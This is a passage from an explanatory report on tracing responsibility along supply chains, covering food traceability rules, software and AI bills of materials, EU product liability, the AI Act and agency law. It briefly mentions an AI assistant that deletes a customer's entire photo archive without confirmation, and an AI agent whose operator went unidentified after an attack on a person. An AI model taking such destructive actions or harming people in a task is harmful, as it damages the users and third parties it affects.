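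FDA also needs the extra time. Congress told it in 2011 to set up a system for receiving and analysing companies' tracing data, but GAO found in January 2026 that it had not yet done so. FDA now expects to finish by July 2028. In the meantime, companies can still keep their records on paper, and FoodNavigator's *What do CPG brands need to know about the updated FSMA 204?* reports that the delay itself did not change any of the requirements.

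Another lettuce outbreak revived the argument in summer 2026. CBS News' *Cyclosporiasis outbreak possibly traced to lettuce from Mexico used by Taco Bell* reported that *Cyclospora*, a parasite, had made thousands of people ill. FDA's *Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) linked the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico, which Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled. Marler, who represents many of the victims, puts the number of people affected at more than 20,000. He writes that the traceback took weeks, largely because records between the packer and the restaurants probably lacked a matching lot code. Beach's *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (2026) reports that the Safe Food Coalition cited the outbreak in August when it asked Congress to end the delay of the food traceability rule.

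FDA has since moved towards more exemptions. Shops and restaurants that sell no more than $250,000 of food a year are already exempt. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that FDA plans guidance to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. FDA scheduled a public meeting for November 6. It is taking written comments until December 6, according to Marler (2026) in *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022*.

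The government's temporary funding expires on December 11, 2026, and in mid-November it was still undecided whether the next funding law would repeat Section 780. FDA's notice of August 2025 only proposed a new compliance date, and FDA's page on the rule still describes it as a proposal, although Marler writes that FDA had already moved the date by regulation. Unless FDA makes the new date final, the delay depends largely on Congress.

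### False labels and quantity checks

Complete records can still describe the wrong food. If the first label is false, every later record repeats it. Someone in the middle of the chain may also mix cheap goods into a genuine lot. A producer with a real certificate, such as one for organic wheat, may sell more under it than the farm could have grown.

DNA tests exposed Europe's horsemeat scandal in 2013. EU law had since 2005 required each food business to record who supplied it and which businesses it supplied, but these hand-over records had not revealed the horsemeat because they listed it as beef. In January 2013, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland published DNA tests of 27 beef burger products. Ten contained horse DNA, mostly in traces, but horsemeat made up 29% of the meat in one burger sold by Tesco. Companies then began testing their own products, and some of Findus's frozen beef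 lasagne in Britain was found to contain more than 60% horse.

After tests exposed the fraud, the records helped investigators trace the lasagne's meat to Spanghero, a French processor. According to the French government, Spanghero had received meat with the customs code for horse on the paperwork and sold it as beef. In 2019, a Paris court convicted four men over the trade. Comparing Spanghero's purchase and sales paperwork would have revealed the contradiction, but each customer normally saw only the paperwork for its own purchases.

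A DNA test can distinguish a horse from a cow, but not organic wheat from ordinary wheat of the same variety. For fraud of that kind, auditors can compare quantities:

unexplained quantity = quantity sold − (quantity received × share left after processing)

In the lettuce example, the processor received 10,000 kg. If it lost 20% in cores and damaged leaves, it had 8,000 kg left, enough for 40,000 bags of 200 g. If it sold 50,000 bags under the code P-88, then 2,000 kg of salad came from somewhere else. US organic inspectors have had to make this kind of comparison, called a mass-balance audit, since March 2024.

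Small frauds can fall within normal variation. If processors lose anywhere from 15% to 25% of their lettuce, 10,000 kg could yield between 37,500 and 42,500 bags without any fraud. A processor that really loses 25% could add 1,000 kg of unrecorded salad without exceeding the upper figure. The check also fails if nobody adds up all the sales. Farm A could sell 600 cases under the code A-17 to each of ten processors, and every processor's books would balance. Because all ten sets of records would include the lot code, FDA could add up the sales and find the extra 5,400 cases. Companies must give FDA their records on request, but the rule doesn't provide for anyone to do that sum routinely.

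## Software bills of materials: listing components before use

A software maker can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) to tell customers what a program contains before they install it, whereas food companies hand over their tracing records after people fall ill.

These lists can be long, because programmers reuse other people's code, which in turn depends on more code. In *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java*, Balliu, Baudry and colleagues (2023) found that the text-extraction software Tika depends directly on 186 components and indirectly on another 563.

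The main purpose of an SBOM is to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects a program. In 2021, a serious flaw was discovered in Log4J, a component many Java programs use to write logs. Finding every affected program was slow and expensive, and Balliu and colleagues argue that published SBOMs would have made it easier.

### A sample entry

Suppose the wholesaler in the order example runs a stock-keeping program. The program uses a library for order forms, and that library uses Log4J. An invented and simplified SBOM entry for Log4J might look like this:

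```
{
  "name": "log4j-core",
  "version": "2.14.1",
  "producer": "Apache Software Foundation",
  "identifier": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1",
  "license": "Apache-2.0",
  "hash": "SHA-256: 7c1e...",
  "needed-by": "order-forms 3.2"
}
```

The identifier is a standard name for one version of one component, so software can look up the entry in databases of known flaws. The hash lets the wholesaler check that the file on its computer is the one listed.

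When someone reports a flaw in Log4j 2.14.1, the wholesaler's security team searches its SBOMs for that component and version to find which programs need attention. The team may still have to ask a program's maker whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and makers can publish the answer in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange).

Finding no match rules out the flaw in the program only if the list is complete and gives the right versions.

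### The 2026 Minimum Elements

In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a list of the minimum that an SBOM should contain. On July 29, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies replaced that list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which raises the number of data fields from seven to 17.

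| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Top-level components | All components, including indirect ones |
| Each component | Supplier, name, version, identifiers, relationships | Producer in place of supplier, plus the licence, a hash and the method of computing it |
| The list itself | Author and time | Also the author's signature, the list's version, its format, the tool that made it, and the stage at which the author made it |
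| Missing information | Mark as a known unknown | State whether it is unknown or withheld |

Under the 2021 version, the stock program's list could stop at the form library and omit Log4J. Under the new version, the list should include every component, however indirect. The author can put them all in one file or link to the component makers' SBOMs, provided the recipient can open all of them.

Neither the signature nor the hashes can reveal a component that the author left out.

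The 2021 version let authors mark a gap without saying whether they lacked the information or were withholding it. Under the 2026 version, they should state which. CISA adds that recipients may treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential details.

This distinction would be useful in the order example if each company listed the services behind its product. The translation firm would mark the model host as unknown, because it deals only with the reseller. The reseller would have to mark the host as withheld. The wholesaler would then know that the reseller can identify the host, although a dishonest reseller could still write "unknown".

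The minimum elements don't cover checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness, which CISA says need a different kind of assurance from a signature. CISA also says tools have improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate SBOM data, but recent tests of those tools give much less reason for confidence.

### Six tools on 26 Java projects

Balliu and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects, 156 runs in all. In 37 runs, the tool failed or produced a list with no components. The researchers compared the other 119 lists with the components reported by Maven, the software that builds these projects. They measured precision, the share of a list's entries that were correct, and recall, the share of a project's components that the list included.

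The results for Spoon, a program for analysing Java code, show why both are necessary. It has 54 components.

| Tool | Entries | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-Info-Go | 23 | 22 | 96% | 41% |
| jbom | 125 | 29 | 23% | 54% |

Almost every entry on the first list was correct, but anyone searching it for a flawed component would more likely than not have failed to find that component. The second list added a few correct entries and 96 wrong ones.

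Across all the projects, Build-Info-Go did best, with average precision of 94% and recall of 87%. OpenRewrite had the highest precision, 96%, but found only 39% of the components. These averages exclude the failed runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the tools performed.

Some errors were small but could still mislead a security team. OpenRewrite listed one networking component as version 4.1.78 when the project used 4.1.79. If the maker had fixed a flaw in 4.1.79, the wrong version number would have caused a false alarm. OpenRewrite also deliberately leaves out components that developers use only for testing. The researchers counted those as misses because a malicious test component can tamper with a program while developers are building it.

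### Why the tools disagree

The disagreement persists in newer tools. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and again a year later with updated versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs. They measured how closely the package lists from each pair of tools matched for a given project.

| Language | Average agreement, 2024 | Average agreement, 2025 | Same tool, 2024 and 2025 versions |
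|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% | 51.62% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% | 52.61% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% | 46.96% |

The last column means that a company could update its SBOM tool and see much of its list change, even though the program hadn't. CISA may be right that the tools have improved since 2021, but there was no sign of improvement between 2024 and 2025.

The tools often use different criteria for what to list, so low agreement doesn't mean that nine entries in ten are wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of this disagreement in 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. For each project, they generated a fresh lockfile, which records the exact version of every component an installation uses, and compared it with lists from three tools.

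On JavaScript projects, the tool cdxgen found about 99% of the components, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. On Rust projects, Syft found all the components. Much of the difference came from components used only for development. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 used only for development. It listed both kinds for projects that used a different package manager.

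Some researchers consider development components clutter because customers never run them. Prado and colleagues argue that a list for developers and a list of what customers run are both useful, and that each entry should be marked so readers can filter the entries. The 2026 guidance defines a dependency as something another component needs to operate, which seems to exclude most testing tools, but it doesn't provide a field for marking them.

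Other gaps have no such justification. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that in one common kind of Python file, Syft and Trivy detected only the components listed with an exact version. A built-in rule in cdxgen skipped any folder called "examples", so the tool missed every component recorded there.

Tools also leave many of the newly recommended fields blank. These are the shares of JavaScript components for which each tool filled in the field, or of lists in the case of the last row:

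| Field | cdxgen | Syft | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier or producer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Licence | 75.8% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Hash | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stage at which the list was made | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Valid lists with little in them

A list can pass a format check and contain almost nothing. According to Wang and colleagues, version 1.5 of CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, has only two mandatory fields. This would satisfy both:

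```
{ "bomFormat": "CycloneDX", "specVersion": "1.5" }
```

All six tools filled in every mandatory field, which Wang and colleagues call an "illusion of completeness". They checked 100 Python projects by hand to see what the lists left out. The best tool found 58.5% of the components, and only 36 of its lists were usable. Another tool, scancode, found no components. Half of its lists contained only the project itself, and the rest contained only scancode.

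Syft and Trivy need a lockfile to identify components, so when Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, both tools returned SBOMs that listed no components. A customer who received one might conclude that the program had no outside components, and therefore none with flaws.

A completed field can be wrong too. Microsoft's tool listed a supplier for 62% of packages in the Python projects, far more than most other tools, but its accuracy on suppliers in the hand-checked sample was under 10%.

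Binary analysis can expose some of these omissions, and CISA suggests it as one way to find them. The analyst searches the finished program, rather than the maker's records, for traces of known components, such as matching hashes, text or stretches of code. If Log4J turns up in the stock program but not in its SBOM, the wholesaler can ask the maker why it was left out.

The method is less reliable for compiling a complete list. In the Java study, jbom was the only tool that worked from the finished program, and it had the lowest precision and recall. It often identified a component but not its version, partly because assembling a program can remove that information.

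SBOM tools can miss software installed by hand, because it may be absent from the records they read. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. About half contained manually installed packages, and leading SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

These studies measured mistakes and differences in approach, not fraud. But a maker that wanted to hide a badly maintained component could leave it off the list, and the omission would look like a tool's mistake. Binary analysis could catch this in a program that runs on the customer's own computers, but not in an online service, because the customer never receives the program.

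### Who makes SBOMs and what they cost

Few open-source projects publish SBOMs for practical use. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, PROFES 2025) searched 26,823 GitHub repositories for SBOMs made for security, transparency or legal compliance, excluding test files and research samples. It found 620 of them in 152 repositories, or about one repository in 180.

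Those lists scored fairly well on quality, averaging 7.07 out of 10. The score is based on correct formatting and completed fields and doesn't check the list against the software, so a well-formatted list that omits components could score well. The researchers still found 2,202 different vulnerabilities by matching the lists to databases of known flaws, without asking the projects anything. The matching failed for 22% of the lists.

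GitHub can generate a list automatically, so customers don't always depend on a project to publish its own. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, collected 10,000 of these generated lists. None met even the 2021 minimum, because they did not name the suppliers. Adoption looks much higher in a Linux Foundation survey that Wang and colleagues cite, in which 90% of 341 organisations were either implementing SBOMs or only planning to use them.

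Several of the main tools are free, so producing a basic list costs little. Most of the expense probably comes from correcting the list, updating it for every release and acting on what it reveals. Reliable estimates of the total cost are scarce, and the US government gave none when it withdrew its main software security rules as too burdensome.

Those rules had required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software makers before using certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The attestation described how a company developed its software and did not list the components. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget director ended the requirement, writing that the rules were "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real security (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software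 and Hardware Security*, 2026).

Agencies can still choose to use the attestation form, and they can include the right to request an SBOM in their contracts. CISA's guidance, published six months later, created no new legal duties.

The European Union, by contrast, will require manufacturers to produce SBOMs for software products on its market from December 2027, as part of each product's technical documentation. The requirement comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024. According to Novikov and colleagues, the act only requires an SBOM to list direct dependencies. The stock program's maker could therefore comply with a list that included the form library but not Log4J, whereas a list that followed CISA's voluntary guidance would include both.

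### Bills of materials for AI

An AI model is also a component, with a version and a maker. CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover models and the data behind them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The general minimum elements for SBOMs apply to AI systems but include no AI-specific fields.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on May 12, 2026, to fill that gap. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends the new elements to supplement an ordinary SBOM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the elements form seven clusters. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers AI systems, models, datasets and infrastructure.

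Such a list for the research agent in the order example might identify the agent's version, the model it runs on, the data its operator used to adapt that model, and the service that hosts it. If the list also named the base model, it could reveal a connection like the one between Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 before a user happened to notice it.

The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as the technology does, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

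### An audit of 124,278 AI supply chains

Model publishers often don't provide the information needed to fill in an AI SBOM. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, began with 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only 7.1% had any declared training dataset, and 29.6% had a declared base model.

For the rest of the audit, the researchers kept models that had attracted some interest or that other models were built on. They traced each one back to its datasets and forward to applications on GitHub, which they found by searching Python code for commands that load the model. They identified 124,278 complete chains of dataset, model and application.

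The most common open licences let anyone reuse a work provided that the licence text and copyright notice go with it. The researchers selected the chains in which the dataset, model and application all had such a licence, then looked for the text and the notice.

| | Number checked | Licence text and copyright notice both present |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
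| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

The gap may reflect the design of the two websites. Projects on GitHub conventionally include a licence file, while people who upload to Hugging Face usually state the licence in the model's description. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found licensing risks, missing information or conflicting information in 55.46% of 908,449 models on Hugging Face.

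Even complete notices were usually lost when a dataset or model was reused. Of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's copyright notice, and of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. The researchers looked for the original wording, so they would have missed rewritten credits. Still, if notices that licences require usually disappear after one step, voluntary details about training data are unlikely to be passed on any further.

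The audit concerns what developers built into their software and under what terms. It doesn't show which model produced any particular output. It also covers only chains documented well enough to follow, so it can't show how common these problems are in other chains.

### Models chosen at run time

An SBOM suits software whose components ship with the product. Replacing a component means issuing a new version, which gets a new list. But an agent can switch models without a new release, when someone changes a setting or a router sends a request to a different model.

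In the order example, the research firm could publish an accurate AI SBOM in January, and its agent might first find and use the translation tool in June. The January list could not have included the tool or the model behind it. An audit like that of Jewitt and colleagues, which connected applications to models named in their code, would have the same problem. Code that contains only a router's address doesn't reveal which model will answer.

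Proposals for run-time SBOMs partly address this. Vought tells agencies that want SBOMs for cloud platforms to request a list of what the live service is running. CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that constant new lists could overwhelm both sides, and notes that makers can instead provide snapshots through an automated interface.

A snapshot can miss a short-lived change. Suppose the translation firm records its setup every hour. At 10:20 its usual model becomes unavailable, a fallback model takes over, and the usual one returns at 10:40. The snapshots at 10:00 and 11:00 would be identical, and a translation made at 10:30 would appear to come from the wrong model. Recording every switch would solve this, but that record would be closer to a log than to a list of components.

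Balliu and colleagues suggest using software to monitor a running program and block any component that is not on the program's SBOM. They point out that the SBOM must be accurate, since a legitimate component left off it could be blocked.

The same idea would limit an agent to a list of approved models and tools. If the research firm had approved only one translation tool, its agent could not have picked another in June. But a monitor at the translation firm could not detect a substitution further down the chain without the tests described earlier. If the firm had approved three models, the list would narrow the search for the source of the 4,000 to those three, as long as the reseller had supplied what the firm ordered.

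## Liability law: who answers when a chain causes harm

The German manufacturer will invoice the wholesaler for 4,000 valves whether or not anyone finds out which model misread the quantity. Liability law determines who bears such a loss, and a court can often decide that without identifying the model. The outcome depends largely on the kind of harm, who suffered it and which company they claim against.

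*Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, contains Europe's newest rules. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Under product liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm caused by its defective product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

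### Software and components

The directive defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a reader cannot claim under the directive for a mistake in an e-book. A model's wrong answer is hard to classify, because the answer is information but the program that produced it is a product. The law is clearer when an agent acts on the answer, for instance by deleting files.

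A component can be a physical part, a piece of software or a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. A model on a host's computers could therefore be a component of an app. The app's maker is liable for a defective component if it built the component in or agreed to someone else doing so. In the directive's example, a smart television is advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If the app is defective, both the television's maker and the app's maker are liable. But a manufacturer doesn't agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending a brand or not prohibiting it.

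That distinction will be hard to apply to agents that choose their own tools. If the research firm's agent picks a translation tool from a public list, the firm could argue that it never agreed to that tool. A claimant could reply that the firm designed the agent to pick tools, and that under the directive a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

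Several companies may be liable for the same harm:

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, possibly because of a component it agreed to |
| Component maker | Its component is defective and made the whole product defective |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that substantially modifies a product | The modified product is defective |
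| Distributor | The victim can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

Under the rule in the last row, a seller must be able to trace a product to escape liability. Like the older food rule, it requires a seller to know only its own supplier, so a victim may have to question one distributor after another. A reseller of model access would probably count as a distributor, since software is a product even when customers only use it online.

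Victims can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover money from the others under national law. No contract can reduce what the victim receives. However, a larger company that uses a small software firm's component may agree not to recover money from that firm. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects.

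### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. People outside a delegation chain can seldom see enough to do this. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has brought a plausible case to court demand relevant evidence the defendant holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also make a company compile scattered evidence into an understandable document, which could help claimants follow the logs of an agent that made hundreds of tool calls.

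This right covers the parties to the case. Under the directive, national law governs evidence held by third parties, so a customer who sues only the maker of an app may not get the model host's log.

If the evidence is still insufficient, the court can presume part of the case:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
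| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

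The last row covers technically complex cases, and the directive names machine learning as an example. Claimants must argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but they don't have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company only has to disclose evidence it holds, so one that never kept logs may not have breached that duty. The court presumes a defect if the law required the product to be able to keep logs and it couldn't. Otherwise, the claimant would probably have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

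### A deleted photo archive

Suppose a private customer asks a photo assistant to delete duplicates from an archive of 20,000 pictures. The assistant delegates the comparison to an image-matching firm, which buys access to a model through a reseller. The model marks every picture as a duplicate, and the assistant deletes the whole archive.

The customer's easiest claim would be against the assistant's maker. The customer would have to show that the archive existed and is gone, and that the assistant was defective. Deleting every picture after a request to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume the defect. Lost files are also typical of that defect. The customer doesn't need to know which model compared the pictures, or even that the assistant used another company's model.

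The maker might try to rebut the claim by proving that the customer deleted the pictures by hand. A log of the assistant's actions would be the maker's best evidence, so the presumptions give companies a reason to keep records even if no law requires them to.

Identifying the exact model matters more if the assistant's maker is insolvent and the customer turns to the model host. The customer would have to prove that the host's model took part, that it was defective and that it made the assistant defective. The host could reply that the fault lay in the assistant's design, because the assistant deleted 20,000 pictures without asking for confirmation. If the reseller had secretly substituted a cheaper model, the developer of the advertised one could defend itself by showing that its model never ran. If the model was a free one from a hobbyist, the customer might have no claim against its supplier.

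Even a successful claim might bring in little money. The directive covers the destruction of data only if the owner doesn't use the data for professional purposes, so a photographer who kept some work pictures in the archive might have no claim for those. The customer also has no material loss if a free backup exists. If a specialist charges €900 to recover the files, the customer can claim that amount. Compensation for the sentimental value of unrecoverable pictures depends on national law.

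A customer who is slow to trace the company responsible may still be able to sue, because the three-year limit for suing starts only when the customer knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. But the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

### The order for 4,000 valves

The directive doesn't help the wholesaler, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes purely financial loss. Contracts largely decide the order example.

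The manufacturer has the easiest case. It has to prove that it received an order from the wholesaler's purchasing assistant, and it can do that with its own records. The purchasing manager wanted only the minimum quantity, but the manufacturer had no way to know that. Most legal systems would probably hold the wholesaler to the order unless the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the quantity was a mistake.

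The wholesaler can then claim against the research firm. It must show that the firm broke a promise, such as to supply accurate figures or to take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss. To show this, the wholesaler needs the summary containing 4,000 and the German terms containing "400,0", but it doesn't need the name of a model unless the contract specified one.

Which model acted matters when the translation firm claims against the reseller. If the reseller promised a named model and supplied another, that alone is a breach of contract. To recover its loss, the translation firm would still have to show that the named model would have read the decimal comma correctly. Testing that model later could support this but not prove it.

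Limits on liability, which are common in business contracts, can make all this tracing worth very little. Suppose the 3,600 extra valves cost $7,200 and the wholesaler can neither return nor resell them. Each supplier has limited its liability to the fees its customer paid over the past year, and the host has excluded liability entirely. With invented limits, and assuming that every claim succeeds, the loss would divide like this:

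| Company | Pays | Recovers from its supplier | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | $7,200 | $600 | $6,600 |
| Research firm | $600 | $50 | $550 |
| Translation firm | $50 | $5 | $45 |
| Reseller | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Model host | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The wholesaler bears almost 92% of the loss even though everyone knows where the error arose. Suing the host directly would also be difficult, because common-law courts seldom compensate someone for purely financial loss if they have no contract with the defendant.

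### Which countries have adopted the directive

An EU directive generally binds companies only through national laws, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass theirs for the revised Product Liability Directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported that some had started by autumn 2025. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June 2026 that only about a third had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, written as the deadline approached, describes many as making no progress, so several will probably miss it.

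The owner of the photo archive could therefore have different rights in different countries. In a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, the owner generally can't enforce it against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the 1985 rules never mentioned software.

Software that was on the market before the deadline stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it. Updates and an AI system's continuous learning can both count as substantial modifications. Replacing the model in an existing app might qualify if it created or increased a hazard and changed the app's performance in a way the maker had not foreseen in its initial risk assessment. The date of the replacement could then determine which law applies.

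### The AI Act's duties on logs and suppliers

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires some companies to keep the records needed for a liability claim. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

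The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, services and components that specifies what information, technical access and other help they will give so that the provider can meet its duties. Suppliers of free, open-source components are generally exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This duty covers the provider's direct suppliers and doesn't require the provider to identify companies further down the chain.

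These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed high-risk uses, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, though many open models are exempt.

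Ordering valves and sorting holiday pictures are not high-risk uses, so the logging duty would cover neither. The photo customer therefore couldn't use a missing log to obtain a presumption that the assistant was defective. Even where the duty applies, companies have to keep logs for only six months, while a claimant has three years to go to court. A company could lawfully delete a log before the victim had found out whom to sue.

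### Blaming the AI in California and Australia

California's AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect on January 1, 2026, rules out a defence that would have made tracing the model pointless. Under the text on GovBuddy's *AB 316* page, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

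The bill may have changed little. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters wrote that it only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be, though they also wrote that injured people would have no recourse if companies could blame the machine.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can present evidence that someone else was at fault. The translation firm couldn't defend itself by blaming the model, but it could blame the reseller for supplying the wrong one. Defendants therefore have a good reason to trace the chain. In California, a negligent defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so showing that another company was at fault can reduce what it owes.

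Australia is considering a similar principle. A parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on November 24, 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, recommendation 22 would require that the law be able to hold a person or company accountable when an AI agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. This would prevent the wholesaler from treating the order as nobody's act, but the recommendation, as Neely paraphrases it, doesn't determine how five companies should share a loss. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet.

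Neely, who writes about AI governance, concludes that companies need to keep good records themselves, because an agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence in a dispute. He would limit formal records to agents that spend money, make commitments for the business or advise customers, since a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings.

### Sub-agents in common law

Courts have long dealt with human agents who delegate their work. Under common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England, Australia and the United States, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's permission. That permission can be explicit or implied by trade custom or the nature of the task. An agent who properly appoints a sub-agent usually remains responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's work.

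In English law, the principal normally has no contract with the sub-agent. A court applied this rule in 1931 in *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank*. A seller had told Barclays to have its goods insured in Beirut, and Barclays passed the instruction to another bank, which didn't insure them. The goods burned. Everyone knew which bank had failed to buy the insurance, but the seller could not recover from it because the two had no contract. A clause in Barclays' own terms protected Barclays, so the seller bore the loss.

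The order example resembles this case, but an AI agent can't fill the human agent's role because it is not a legal person. It can't owe a duty, pay compensation or be a defendant. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) identifies this as a direct challenge to the law of agency. If the purchasing assistant "appoints" the research agent, the responsibility that a human agent would keep must fall on a company, but the doctrine doesn't determine which one.

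The companies themselves are legal persons, but most of them are not agents in the legal sense. The reseller sells model access on its own account and has no power to make contracts for the wholesaler. Permission is also difficult to establish. The purchasing manager did not know about the translation tool and the assistant had no information about it, so the manager can hardly have agreed to its use.

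Part of agency law still applies to AI agents. An agent who only appears to have authority can bind a principal who created that appearance. Thomson Geer notes that people who deal with an AI agent may reasonably assume that it is an authorised person, although its authority is harder to check. The firm adds that many AI agents respond differently to similar inputs, which makes it harder to judge what a company should have foreseen.

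### Should the operator answer for every model?

One position is that the operator should be liable for harm its agent causes, whichever model acted. The operator chose to use the agent, can limit what it does and can buy insurance. Victims could get compensation without investigating the chain, and the operator would use tracing mainly to recover money from its suppliers. A Canadian tribunal took roughly this approach in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the airline's website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and did not need to find out which software had written the answer.

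The opposing position is that without tracing, liability falls on whoever is easiest to find, while those best able to prevent the harm escape it. The wholesaler can check its own large orders, but the translation firm can correct decimal commas for every customer at once. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a UK parliamentary committee recommended due diligence duties for both AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems.

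A simple calculation suggests that tracing does not have to be perfect to influence a supplier. Suppose decimal-comma errors cost 1,000 of the translation firm's customers $500 each in a year, and a reliable check would cost the firm $20,000. If the firm must pay in full whenever someone traces an error to it, and p is the share of errors traced, then:

expected payments = 1,000 × $500 × p = $500,000 × p

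The check is worth buying once p exceeds 4%. But if contracts cap the firm's liability at $10 per customer, the firm would pay only $10,000 even if customers traced every error, so it would save money by not fixing the fault. In this example, the cap protects the firm far more than poor tracing does. Customers could still leave, but only if they knew which supplier was causing the errors.

Operator liability has the stronger case as a way to compensate victims, because it spares them the hardest part of tracing and a business that uses an agent for profit can reasonably bear the risk. It is weaker as a way to prevent harm, because small operators may lack both the technical knowledge to find a supplier's fault and the bargaining power to make the supplier pay for it. Joint liability, as in the EU directive, reduces this problem by letting the victim claim directly against a component maker,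 but the directive doesn't cover the financial losses that businesses are most likely to suffer.

Operator liability also works only if someone can find the operator. Scott Shambaugh would have gained nothing from a rule that made MJ Rathbun's operator liable, because he didn't know who that was. A claim against the model's developer would have required him to identify the model, and the operator never named it. A due diligence duty on developers wouldn't have compensated him either, but a regulator could enforce one without tracing the attack to a particular model.

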